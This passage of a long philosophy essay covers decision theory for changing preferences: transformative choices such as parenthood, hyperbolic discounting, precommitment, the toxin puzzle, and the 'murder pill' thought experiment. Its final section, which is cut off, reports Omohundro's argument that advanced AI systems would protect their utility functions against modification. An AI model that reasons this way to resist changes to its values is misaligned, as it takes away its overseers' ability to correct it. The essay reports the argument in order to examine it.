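New parents often say that holding the baby taught them how important family is, as if they had discovered a fact. If there are facts about what is valuable, Clara can treat her future opinion as evidence. Someone who knows that a better forecast will make her 70% confident of rain should normally be 70% confident now. Similarly, if Clara thinks that mothers are better judges of parenthood's value, she should move her own estimate towards 12.

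But Clara shouldn't always defer to her later opinion. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be convinced he is floating in outer space. He has no reason to start believing it now. Clara would have to decide whether becoming a mother is more like seeing a better forecast or more like eating the mushrooms. Pettigrew's main objection is that the view requires far too many facts. There would have to be a correct answer to whether a life among books is better than one in the countryside, and by how much.

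### Decisions that change who decides

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that ordinary rational choice has no firm basis in cases like these, because the person who makes the decision and the person who lives with it judge by different standards. She mentioned a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends with children. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. It is unclear whether his earlier or later standards should determine if he chose well.

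Clara's preferences about her own preferences might help to decide whose desires should count. She might prefer childlessness and still wish that she wanted a child. Pettigrew discusses the proposal that she should follow these *higher-order* preferences, and finds it incomplete. After the birth, Clara would probably want a child and be glad that she did, so her higher-order preferences would have changed too. And when the two levels conflict, she doesn't have to change the lower-order preference. She could decide that her wish to be more maternal is just a worry about what other people think. David Strohmaier, who reviewed the book in 2021, thought readers might want more than three pages on this proposal, particularly as higher-order utilities return near the end of the book.

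L. A. Paul raised a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argued that nobody can know what having a child is like before having one. If Clara can't know what it is like, she can't put a value on it, so she has no expected utility to maximise. Paul proposes that Clara instead ask whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like, since she can put a value on that discovery in advance.

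In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) doubts that this threatens rational choice. She thinks experiences as unknowable as Paul describes are very rare, and that we can usually know what an experience will be like before we have it. Clara has spent plenty of time with friends' children and can at least make a rough estimate. Paul's remedy isn't very appealing either, because curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child. It also leaves open which of Clara's selves should decide how much the discovery is worth.

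Chang thinks the real challenge comes from choices that change a person through the act of choosing. On her view, Clara might commit herself to motherhood and thereby give herself a new reason for it. She would then be deciding what kind of person to be, rather than predicting who she will become. The danger is that people could justify anything this way. The philosopher Jerry Cohen's mafioso, for example, would have reason to shoot his enemies' kneecaps just because he had chosen to. Chang replies that our power to create reasons has limits. Even so, Clara could know that either commitment would give her a good reason to stick to it and still have no idea which one to make.

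### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew himself proposes that Clara should compromise. He treats a person as a kind of corporation made up of her selves at different times, with the present self as its temporary chief executive. The present self decides on behalf of all the selves. It should use its own probabilities and a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

For each way that things might turn out, Clara takes the utility that each of her past, present and future selves would give it. She multiplies each utility by that self's weight and adds up the results:

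U(s) = α₁·u₁(s) + α₂·u₂(s) + α₃·u₃(s) + …

Here *s* is a full description of one way things might go, including how her values would develop. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on add up to 1. She then calculates each option's expected utility in the usual way, using her present probabilities.

If we ignore her past selves and give her future self a weight of *w*, her present self has a weight of 1 − *w*. If she is certain how her values would change, the two options come to:

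- Parenthood: 4(1 − *w*) + 12*w* = 4 + 8*w*
- Childlessness: 10(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 10

She should have the child only if 4 + 8*w* is more than 10, so *w* must be more than 0.75. If she gives both selves equal weight, parenthood is worth 8, and she should stay childless.

Clara's probabilities matter too. Suppose *w* is 0.8, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that her values won't change. If they do change, parenthood is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4, and if they don't, it is worth 4. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 × 10.4 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.48, so she should stay childless, though she should have the child if she were certain her values would change. This also partly answers Paul, because Clara doesn't have to know what motherhood would be like for her if she can say how likely the various possibilities are.

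Pettigrew argues that she should average her selves' utilities but not their probabilities. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, so they can't complain if the present self makes the best use of the evidence, including any evidence about what the others believe. Their values have no common aim like this, at least if there is no single correct set of values, so a future self whose values the present self ignored could fairly say that it had been left out.

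His argument for taking an average is that a compromise shouldn't be further from the selves' values than it needs to be. If one self values parenthood at 4 and another at 12, a compromise of 15 is further from both values than 12 is. However many outcomes and selves there are, if a compromise isn't a weighted average of the selves' values, some weighted average is closer to every self's values, provided we measure distance as we do between points in space.

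This shows that if Clara has to compromise, she should do so by averaging, but she might deny that she has to compromise. Pettigrew compares her duty to her future selves with a moral duty to other people affected by her decision. The comparison is weakest in the cases he cares about. If Clara stays childless, the self who would have given parenthood a value of 12 never exists and so cannot complain that Clara ignored her, while the childless self who does exist will be satisfied.

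### Is a mother's 12 the same as Clara's 12?

The calculation also assumes that both selves use the same scale. As we saw with Nadia, we can double all of a person's utilities without changing the preferences they represent. If we double only the mother's utilities, she values parenthood at 24, and the total for parenthood becomes 4(1 − *w*) + 24*w* = 4 + 20*w*. This is more than 10 whenever *w* is more than 0.3. At equal weights, Clara should now have the child, even though nothing about her or the child has changed.

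The zero point matters as well. If we add 8 to all the mother's utilities instead of doubling them, she values parenthood at 20, and the threshold is 0.375. The threshold wouldn't change if we were averaging the utilities of two people who will both exist whatever we decide, because adding 8 to one person's utilities would raise every option by the same amount. But the mother exists only if Clara has the child, so adding 8 to her utilities raises only the parenthood option.

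Economists have long faced the same difficulty in comparing different people's utilities, and Pettigrew considers several of their solutions. One is to give everybody's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everybody's best outcome a utility of 1. But then a lemon ice cream would have a higher utility for a man each time he imagined a more horrifying torture, because it would be further up his scale from the worst thing he could think of.

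The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining ourselves in other people's positions. Clara would ask whether she would rather be herself today, having lost her job, or herself as a mother whose son has lost his. If she can rank enough positions like these, and gambles between them, she can put both selves' desires on one scale. Paul's argument is a serious obstacle, since Clara would have to know what being a mother is like.

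Clara also can't line up the scales by using two things she is sure she'll value as much after the birth as before, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Utilities apply to whole outcomes, and an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream is also one in which she either has a child or doesn't. Her attitude to the whole outcome will change even if her attitude to ice cream doesn't. At most, she can say that chocolate will still be better than vanilla by the same amount, which fixes the size of the unit but not the zero point.

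Pettigrew's solution is to compare a change in Clara's values with the difference in value between two things she already values. Suppose she now gives 10 to her current childless life and 2 to the same life without her closest friend. If she judges that the value she gives parenthood would rise by as much as the difference between these, it would rise by 8, from 4 to 12. One more judgement of this kind, about another outcome, would fix the rest of her scale as a mother.

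This is easier for her than Harsanyi's method, because she only has to compare the sizes of two gaps. But one of those gaps spans the change she finds hard to imagine. Her friends with children can tell her how much their feelings changed, though they may misremember how they felt before. If she can only say that the mother's figure is between 12 and 24, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75, a range that includes most of the weights she might seriously consider.

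### How much weight should a future self have?

Pettigrew gives a rational person wide freedom in choosing the weights, but he thinks some choices are more reasonable than others. Following Parfit, he suggests that a self should count for more if it is closely connected to the present one, for instance through shared memories, beliefs and values. Past selves can earn some weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self. A woman whose younger self worked nights to pay for her training may owe some weight to what that younger self wanted.

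The nobleman can therefore give his later self little weight, because they have so little in common. Pettigrew uses a modern version of the case, in which Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to donate a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows he'll prefer not to when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, even if the older Fernando would want the money much more strongly, because the older Fernando's values would then be even further from his present ones and would get correspondingly less weight.

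Whether the weight shrinks enough depends on the rule that sets it. In Clara's case, suppose the mother's weight is 2 divided by the change in how much she values parenthood. If that value rises from 4 to 12, her weight is 2/8 = 0.25, and parenthood is worth 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6. If it rises from 4 to 24, her weight is 2/20 = 0.1, and parenthood is still worth 6. But if her weight fell more slowly than this, her preference could still prevail if she cared enough, and Pettigrew gives no exact rule that would prevent this.

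Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives people very little guidance. Its rational part requires only that the weights add up to 1, which doesn't settle whether Fernando should sign. She then reverses the example. In the published book, the older Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri's Fernanda wants the portraits now, and knows that when she retires she will prefer to give to charity. If we should favour the self whose values are closest to our present ones, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits.

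That seems wrong to Burri, who thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her future self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this, but it also allows many other considerations, and Burri concludes that it offers little more than some useful pointers. She still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

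We approve of the nobleman's plan partly because we like his ideals. If he were a young reactionary who feared that experience would make him kinder to the peasants, few of us would want his wife to keep her promise. So the example doesn't show that present values deserve priority just because they are present.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Clara's friends might tell her to stop calculating, because if she has a child, she'll be glad she did. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman pointed out in 2009 that similar reasoning can go badly wrong, though it seems sensible enough when people use it, as they often do, to decide whether to go for a run.

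Pettigrew discusses a case of this type, in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and won't wish she had had a different one. She would be glad she hadn't waited, but she should obviously wait.

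Her mistake is to compare the two children from the perspective of a mother who already has one of them. Whichever child she had, she would rank him above the one she might have had instead. She would be glad of either choice, so gladness gives her no reason to prefer one. On Pettigrew's view, she should compare how much she would value having the first child if she had him with how much she would value having the second if she had him. If both values are 10, they cancel out, and her present preference for waiting settles the matter.

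It is a little worrying that the answer depends on this tie. Suppose Deborah now gives 3 to conceiving at once and 9 to waiting, and that the illness would make her love the first child so much that she would give 20 to having had him. At equal weights, conceiving now is worth 11.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. By the formula, she should then conceive now, because it counts the child's cancer only through how much her various selves care about it. She has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on her future feelings, and we can't expect a theory of how to combine her own desires to supply it.

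Clara, too, would be glad of either choice. Her friends are right that as a mother she would be glad she had the child, but they have forgotten that she would also be glad she hadn't if she stayed childless. The relevant comparison is 12 against 10, which favours parenthood by much less than they suggest, and Clara still has to weigh it against her present preference.

Some choices have the opposite effect, making people prefer the option they rejected. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist imagined someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. He argued that she should consider only how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she doesn't lead. This can give her an answer, since she may dislike one life much less than the other.

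But if that is all that counts, a person can do well by becoming easy to please. Suppose Clara could take a pill that would make her love watching paint dry. She gives that life 0 now and would give it 40 after the pill. She should take the pill according to Bykvist's test, because 40 is more than either 10 or 12. Pettigrew's average is 40*w*, where *w* is the weight of her future self, so she should take the pill on his view whenever *w* is more than 0.25. He can avoid this by giving very little weight to a self whose values are so far from her present ones.

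That defence has a drawback when a person's values change for the better. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then find the book disappointing. Suppose she now values writing it at 9 and not writing it at 5, but would value having written it at only 3 afterwards. If her future self has weight *w*, writing it is worth 9 − 6*w*, which is less than 5 when *w* is more than two-thirds. In that case she shouldn't write it, because she would learn enough to see its faults. We could reduce her future self's weight because that self's standards are so different from her present ones. That could allow Cheragh to write the novel, but it would discount the one self who knows how good the novel is.

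## What should an agent do when it foresees that its preferences will reverse?

Clara's and Cheragh's values would change permanently as a result of their choices. Preferences can also reverse briefly, just because time passes. On Monday evening a woman sets her alarm for six because she wants to go running. At six she would rather sleep, and by nine she wishes she had gone. She could have predicted this on Monday. Even if she is sure that she should follow her evening preference, she still has a practical problem, because she will be acting on different desires when the alarm rings.

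Economists call such reversals *dynamic inconsistency*. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they usually mean that people seem to change their minds over time, for example by putting off a task until tomorrow and then putting it off again.

### How waiting can reverse a preference

Hugo can have £60 on day 9 or £100 on day 10. Like most people, he *discounts* the future, which means that a reward is worth less to him the longer he has to wait for it. Suppose its value to him is the amount divided by 1 plus the delay in days. On day 0, the £100 is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the £60 is worth 60/10 = 6, so he plans to wait for the £100. On day 9, the £60 is available at once and is worth 60, while the £100 is still a day away and is worth 100/2 = 50. He takes the £60, although he has learned nothing new about either sum.

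This pattern is *hyperbolic* discounting. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, gives the general formula as

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Hugo's k is 1.

Under *exponential* discounting, every day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. If Hugo multiplied by 0.9 for each day, the £100 would be worth about 34.9 on day 0 and the £60 about 23.2. On day 9 they would be worth 90 and 60. The ratio is 3 to 2 on every day from 0 to 9, so he would never change his mind. An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. With a daily factor of 0.5, Hugo would prefer the £60 on every day and would take it as planned.

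Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved a more general result about someone who spends a fixed stock of money over time and keeps reconsidering his plan. If he gives dates less weight the further off they are, he will stick to his original plan only if he discounts at a constant rate. In that case he gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, so he has no reason to divide his money between them differently when 1957 comes. He can also give extra weight to a particular date, such as his birthday, without becoming inconsistent, because that extra weight doesn't depend on how far off the date is.

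Animals behave more like Hugo than like an exponential discounter. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), Ainslie let ten pigeons peck a key for a little food immediately or wait and get more food later. Most pecked almost every time. But when they could peck a second key beforehand to keep the first from becoming available, three of the ten consistently did so, forcing themselves to wait. In other experiments that Ainslie reviews, animals and people preferred the larger reward when both rewards were far off, then switched as the smaller one got close. The hyperbolic formula fitted their choices better than the exponential one.

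The human evidence is harder to interpret. Ainslie himself warned that people in experiments tend to say what they think is rational, or what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Asked the usual questions, many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would wait from day 100 to day 101 for the extra dollar. They give both answers today, so we don't know whether they would change their minds on day 100. Some may also want the $10 now because they don't trust the experimenter to come back.

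In *Working over Time* (2015), the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger questioned the same people more than once. They found very little inconsistency in choices about money, but considerably more in choices about how to spread out tedious work. The people who put off more work were also more likely to want a way to commit themselves in advance. So Hugo's preference for the £60 may be less typical than the runner's preference for her bed.

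Researchers also disagree about the exact shape of the discount curve, but Hugo's preference reverses under both Ainslie's theory and that of the economist David Laibson. Laibson proposed that people reduce the value of anything that isn't immediate by a fixed proportion and otherwise discount at a constant rate. If Hugo halves the value of any delayed reward and multiplies it by 0.9 for each day of delay, the £100 is worth about 17.4 to him on day 0 and the £60 about 11.6. On day 9 the £60 is worth 60 and the £100 is worth 45. Ainslie objects that the data show a smooth curve rather than a sudden step.

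### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and still get home, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

Suppose that before the song begins, Ulysses assigns a utility of 100 to hearing it and sailing home with his hands free, 90 to doing the same while tied in painful ropes, 60 to blocking his own ears with wax and getting home without hearing it, and 0 to dying. He knows that once he hears the Sirens, he will want to reach them more than anything else. Before the song, he chooses between ropes, wax and free hands. If he chooses free hands, he must choose again during the song whether to sail on or steer towards the Sirens.

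A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and ignores that he will later want to abandon it. A *sophisticated* agent works out what he would do at the second stage and picks the best plan that he would carry out. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when he comes to prefer something else. The three agents get very different results, measured by what Ulysses wants before he hears the song.

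| Agent | Before the song | During the song | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps his hands free | Steers towards the Sirens | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with ropes on board | Has himself tied up | Begs, but can't steer | 90 |
| Sophisticated, without ropes | Blocks his ears | Hears nothing and sails on | 60 |
| Resolute | Keeps his hands free | Sails on | 100 |

In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez uses a decision tree of this shape to model temptation in general. The tree also fits Hugo's choice. If he can pay £5 on day 0 to make sure he waits, he gets £60 by being naive, £95 by being sophisticated and £100 by being resolute.

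Strotz recommended sophistication, which he divided into two strategies. One is *precommitment*, in which we remove a later option or attach a penalty to it, as Ulysses does with the ropes. Strotz precommitted by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The other strategy is *consistent planning*, in which we reject plans that we won't follow and choose the best of those that we will, as Ulysses does with the wax.

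The economist Peter Hammond, who introduced the name "sophisticated" in 1976, used the example of a man who wants to try a drug and then stop. If he knows that he won't want to stop once he has tried it, his best realistic plan is not to try it.

Strotz thought people would precommit much more often if they could be sure of the future. In a shipwreck, for example, Ulysses could drown in his ropes when he would otherwise have swum to safety. If the probability of a wreck is *p*, the ropes are worth 90 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the 60 he gets from the wax when *p* is above a third.

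Sophisticated choice fits expected-utility theory well. At each stage the agent maximizes expected utility by his preferences at the time, and he treats his own future behaviour as another fact to predict. He may give something up to remove an option, only because he expects to misuse it.

### Binding yourself

Thomas Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describes how people deal with foreseen preference reversals in ordinary life. Someone who knows that she'll want to watch a film tonight will normally ask for a hotel room with a television. But if she wants to be asleep by ten, she may ask for a room without one, because she knows she'll be tempted to watch. Schelling calls this skill of frustrating one's own later preferences *self-command*. People also use it when they put the alarm clock on the far side of the room, keep no cigarettes in the house, or do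 embarrassing business by telephone so as not to lose their nerve.

The law gives people little help in binding themselves against a later change of preference. Schelling points out that in the United States, a man can't sign a contract that lets a weight-loss clinic hold him after he asks to leave. He can agree to pay only if the clinic keeps him, but the staff still have to let him out. A promise is legally binding only if somebody else receives it, and that person can always release the promiser, so a man who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes. He can bind himself by joining the army, but that works because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

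Schelling imagines a state that would enforce such vows, perhaps by letting the police search a smoker's home at any time and confiscate his cigarettes. He doesn't endorse the idea. People might make all kinds of binding commitments that they came to regret, and we could learn only from experience whether they would be better off.

Schelling is also unsure whose side an outsider should take. In a film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab begs them to stop, but afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right. He came to doubt this because Ahab understood what was at stake better than anybody, and Schelling was in no pain when he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live. He noticed a similar bias in his views about getting up in the morning, which he wrote down only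 when he was awake. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against his own later life, just as he could not weigh one person's pain against another's life.

In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn proposes a rule for deciding when to interfere with a later self. An agent should judge in advance whether each situation it might be in would give it a superior point of view, as learning something does, an inferior one, as brainwashing does, or an incomparable one. It should seek superior points of view, guard against inferior ones, and not worry about incomparable ones. On this rule Ulysses should clearly use the ropes, because the song clouds his judgement. But the rule doesn't help with Ahab until we have decided whether pain distorts his view of what his life is worth or lets him appreciate something he couldn't before.

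### Why keep to a plan you now want to drop?

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). It is attractive because, as the table shows, the resolute Ulysses gets everything the sophisticated one gets and avoids the ropes. Strotz had already stated the main objection. If a plan is no longer the best one by your present preferences, the fact that it was best when you made it is no reason to follow it. Ulysses needs to be resolute only because he prefers, during the song, to steer towards the Sirens, and according to this objection his earlier plan gives him no reason to resist that preference.

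McClennen replied that we should consider how the plan affects each of an agent's successive selves. Suppose the enchanted Ulysses assigns a utility of 100 to reaching the Sirens, 20 to sailing past with his hands free, and 10 to sailing past in ropes. Both before and during the song, Ulysses would rather sail past free than tied up. If the earlier self could rely on the later self to sail past, it could leave the ropes off, and both would gain.

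Johanna Thoma objects, as Bermúdez reports, that this requires too much of the later self. He has to be close enough to the earlier self to respect its plans, but separate enough that his own preferences don't simply decide the matter. This is difficult because once his hands are free, he can get 100 by steering towards the Sirens, and the earlier self can no longer tie him up.

David Gauthier, who also defended resoluteness, argued that we should assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts. People who keep to their plans generally do better than people who reconsider them at every temptation, so it is rational to be someone who keeps to their plans and to act accordingly. Thoma answers that the temptation will reappear when we compare ways of deliberating. On day 9, Hugo may agree that he should keep to his plans in general, but "keep to my plans after today" will look even better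 to him, because it lets him have the £60 as well.

Michael Bratman offers a more modest defence, arguing that people need stable intentions to do anything complicated, so there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, he adds that a planner should consider how she will view her decision once the plan is over. Someone saving for retirement may prefer one more small treat every month, but if she gives in every month, she will regret it at sixty-five. He doesn't make this an absolute rule, because people sometimes regret things for bad reasons.

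Bratman's condition seems right for temptations that pass, since the runner lying in bed at six knows that by nine she'll agree with her evening self. It is much less useful when people change permanently. If Parfit's young nobleman became a conservative and kept his land, he wouldn't regret it in old age, so the condition would give him no reason to carry out his socialist plan.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that we need resoluteness even for ordinary temptations. Suppose you are surfing the web when you should be writing a memo. No single extra second will ruin the memo, but thousands of them together will. They argue that you don't have to pick a stopping time and stick to it, as long as you stop early enough. This is sensible for temptations made up of many tiny choices, but it doesn't apply to Ulysses, who has only one chance to steer.

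### How anyone manages to resist

Even if it is rational to be resolute, we may wonder how people manage it. The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice held that willpower is a limited resource. In the experiment that made the theory famous, students who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolate chip cookies gave up sooner on a difficult puzzle than students who had eaten the cookies. But when many laboratories tried to replicate the effect in 2016, they found little evidence for it.

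Ainslie thinks the usual accounts of resolute choice don't explain enough. If resolute choice just means not thinking about the temptation, he says, it is like holding your breath, which may get you through a moment of panic but not through days of craving. He suggests that people resist by treating each choice as one of a series.

Suppose that once a week for ten weeks, Hugo can have £60 that day or £100 the next day. If he considers only the first week, the £60 is worth 60 to him and the £100 is worth 50, so he takes the £60. If he has to make one choice for all ten weeks, he picks the larger sums, because they are worth about 85.2 in total and the smaller ones about 82.5. Only the first £60 is immediate, and in the other nine weeks the larger sum is worth more to him. If he discounted at a constant rate, grouping the choices would make no difference.

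The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this with students who faced five weekly choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger sum a week later. The students chose the larger sum substantially more often when they had to decide for all five weeks together. The effect was weaker when they chose week by week after the researchers had suggested that their current choice might show how they would choose later. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats that had to choose for three trials at once.

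Outside the laboratory, nobody forces a smoker to decide today about all her future cigarettes, but Ainslie argues that she treats today's cigarette as a precedent. Suppose an angel told her either that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow or that she would never smoke again after today, whatever she did now. In both cases, she would have no reason to refuse this cigarette. She has a reason only because she doesn't know whether she will smoke in the future and will judge how likely it is by what she does now.

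This gives her a present reason to keep to her plan, so, unlike McClennen's agent, she doesn't need to act against her strongest preference. But it also gives her a reason to look for exceptions. A dieter can eat what he likes at Thanksgiving without expecting to do the same the next day, and a clever dieter will find many other days to treat as exceptions. This problem is a version of Thoma's objection to Gauthier, and people seem to deal with it by making their rules so clear that an exception is hard to disguise.

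### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which being resolute would be worth a million dollars. A billionaire offers Priya the money if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and the money will reach her account in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin, but she may not use hypnosis or arrange a penalty for not drinking it.

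Suppose a day of illness is as bad for Priya as losing $10,000. Forming the intention and drinking the toxin is worth $990,000 to her, and never forming the intention is worth nothing. Forming it and then changing her mind would be worth the full million, but she can't plan to do that, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. She knows that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She therefore expects not to drink it, so she can't sincerely intend to.

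Kavka concludes that we can't form intentions at will, any more than we can believe whatever we like. Intentions depend on reasons for the act itself, just as beliefs depend on evidence. Priya has a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so on Kavka's view she can't form the intention.

Fumagalli (2021) points out in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* that nobody's preferences change in this story, unlike in cases of temptation. That makes it a good test of whether a plan alone can give someone a reason to act. Gauthier and McClennen think it can. They hold that Priya's best overall plan is to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, so she should carry it out. Levy argues against Gauthier in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that the intention could be rational without making it rational to drink.

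Fumagalli takes a position between Gauthier's and Kavka's. He agrees with Gauthier that we should judge an intention by the results of the whole course of action. But he thinks that whether a person can rationally form the intention to drink the toxin depends on how much control she has over forming and revising her intentions. An agent that could fix an intention and be sure of keeping it could win the money, but most people would fail.

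The $990,000 gives Priya an excellent reason to be unable to change her mind tomorrow. It doesn't follow that she should drink the toxin if she finds tomorrow that she can still change her mind. By then she would be making herself ill for nothing, and she wouldn't regret pouring it away. The runner can better defend her plan, because by nine o'clock she will be glad she got up. We can therefore accept Bratman's case for resisting temptation without accepting that Priya should drink.

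### Putting a price on temptation

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that we can explain much of this behaviour without supposing that preferences reverse at all. In their theory an agent ranks *menus*, which are sets of options that she will choose from later, and a tempting option can make a menu worse even if she never takes it. Each option has a value *u*, for how good she thinks it is on reflection, and a value *v*, for how tempting it is. The value of a menu is

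max(u + v) − max v

The first term is the highest total of *u* and *v* for any option on the menu, and she will choose the option with that total. The second term is the *v* of the most tempting option.

Maya is choosing a restaurant. For her, salad has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, and cake has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 5.

- A menu with only salad is worth 10 − 0 = 10.
- A menu with only cake is worth 9 − 5 = 4.
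- A menu with both is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She eats the salad, because its total of 10 beats the cake's 9, but resisting the cake costs her 5.

Maya would therefore give up to 5 units of utility to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. On the standard theory, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, so the cake would make no difference if she was going to have salad anyway. If the cake's *v* were 7, its total would be 11 and she would eat it, so the menu with both would be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as cake alone.

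The theory keeps the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, applies them to gambles between menus, and adds an axiom that people can break. It therefore does more than redescribe outcomes by counting "salad, after resisting cake" as different from "salad". Under the added axiom, a menu that combines two others must be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she'll feel like salad or cake may prefer a menu with both to either alone, which breaks the axiom. As Strotz observed, people often pay to keep their options open for reasons like hers, so the theory works best for an agent who already knows what she should choose.

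The effort of resisting the song also changes the comparison between the resolute Ulysses and the sophisticated one. The resolute Ulysses scored 100 only because we counted that effort as zero. If it would lower his score by more than 10, he should ask for the ropes, even if he is certain that he could sail past without them.

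## Would an agent give up one of its own values for a gain?

Maya would pay to keep cake off the menu. If she could stop liking cake, she could eat anywhere without that expense, but she would be giving up the value itself. Losing a taste for cake hardly matters, so writers on this subject usually consider a value that its owner would hate to lose.

### The murder pill

Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does, and he doesn't want anyone to be murdered. The online article *Preference stability* explains that he will refuse the pill because he expects that he would act on the new desire, and he now thinks those deaths would be bad, even though his future self would approve of them.

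Gandhi follows what we can call the *current-values rule*. Under this rule, an agent should accept a change to its values only if the change raises expected utility as measured by its current values.

The rule doesn't require Gandhi to refuse every such pill. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a pill that only makes murder seem acceptable and leaves his other values alone, so he might never kill anyone. Suppose he counts each life saved or lost as 1, and a donor will fund a clinic that saves five lives if he takes the pill. If the pill creates a 10% chance that he will kill one person, the clinic adds 5 and the risk subtracts 0.1, so he should take it.

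A committed pacifist probably also cares about who does the killing. If a death at Gandhi's own hands counts for 100, the risk subtracts 10 and he should refuse. He should accept only if the chance that he will kill someone is below 5%. He also has to consider the risk over the rest of his life, because the changed Gandhi would have little reason to look for an antidote. A 1% chance each year comes to about a 26% chance of at least one killing over thirty years, far above the 5% limit.

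The post asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, such as being the only person who could stop a researcher from completing a disastrous AI system. According to the rule, he should take it if he cares enough about the people who would otherwise die. Richard Kennaway, a commenter, complained that we can make almost any means look justified by making the ends important enough. He is right, but this applies to anything with a finite weight, whether or not the agent's values change. Gandhi could refuse all these offers by giving absolute priority to never becoming a killer, but he would then have the same trouble with tiny risks as Omar.

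### The depression pill

The post compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is very depressed and certain that life is terrible, meaningless and not going to improve. A pill would cure him permanently without side effects. He refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to believe everything is fine, which he now considers a delusion. Charlie follows the same rule as Gandhi, yet most people think Gandhi is right to refuse his pill and Charlie should take his.

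One explanation is that Charlie has forgotten some of his own values. Another commenter, Alicorn, suggested that he might care about his family, who suffer because of his depression. Suppose he values seeing his life as it really is at 10 and being cheerful but wrong about it at 2. If he also values his recovery at 12 for his family's sake, then taking the pill is worth 14 and refusing it is worth 10, so by his current values he should take it.

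Charlie may also be wrong about the facts. The rule requires him to use his current values, but he can still question his beliefs, including his prediction that "things will never improve". Suppose he assigns a value of 0 to being miserable and wrong about his life, and thinks there is only a 40% chance that his gloomy view is accurate. Refusing the pill is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, because he will probably see his life more accurately afterwards. He should take the pill whenever he thinks the chance that he is right is below about 56%. But his illness makes him certain that he is right, so he may be unable to do this calculation when he needs it.

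These replies don't apply if Charlie cares about nobody else and his gloom is purely a judgement of value. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists two common intuitions. The first is that taking a pill that changes what you think is right doesn't change what is right, which supports Gandhi's refusal. The second is that people can be mistaken about what is right and can learn more about it. If so, Charlie could be mistaken about what his life is worth, and the pill might correct the mistake. But he can't tell from his current values whether a pill would correct his view or corrupt it.

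I think the pills seem so different mainly because we share Gandhi's value and don't share Charlie's.

A murderer following the same rule would refuse a pill that would make him hate killing, though most of us would want him to take it. The rule helps an agent pursue whatever values it already has, so we can't use it to show that those values are worth keeping. It also doesn't settle whether other people may force the pill on the murderer or on Charlie.

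### Why machines might refuse the pill

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied similar reasoning to machines. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He explained why in a talk based on the paper, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*:

1. A system that can change its own software can affect everything it does from then on.
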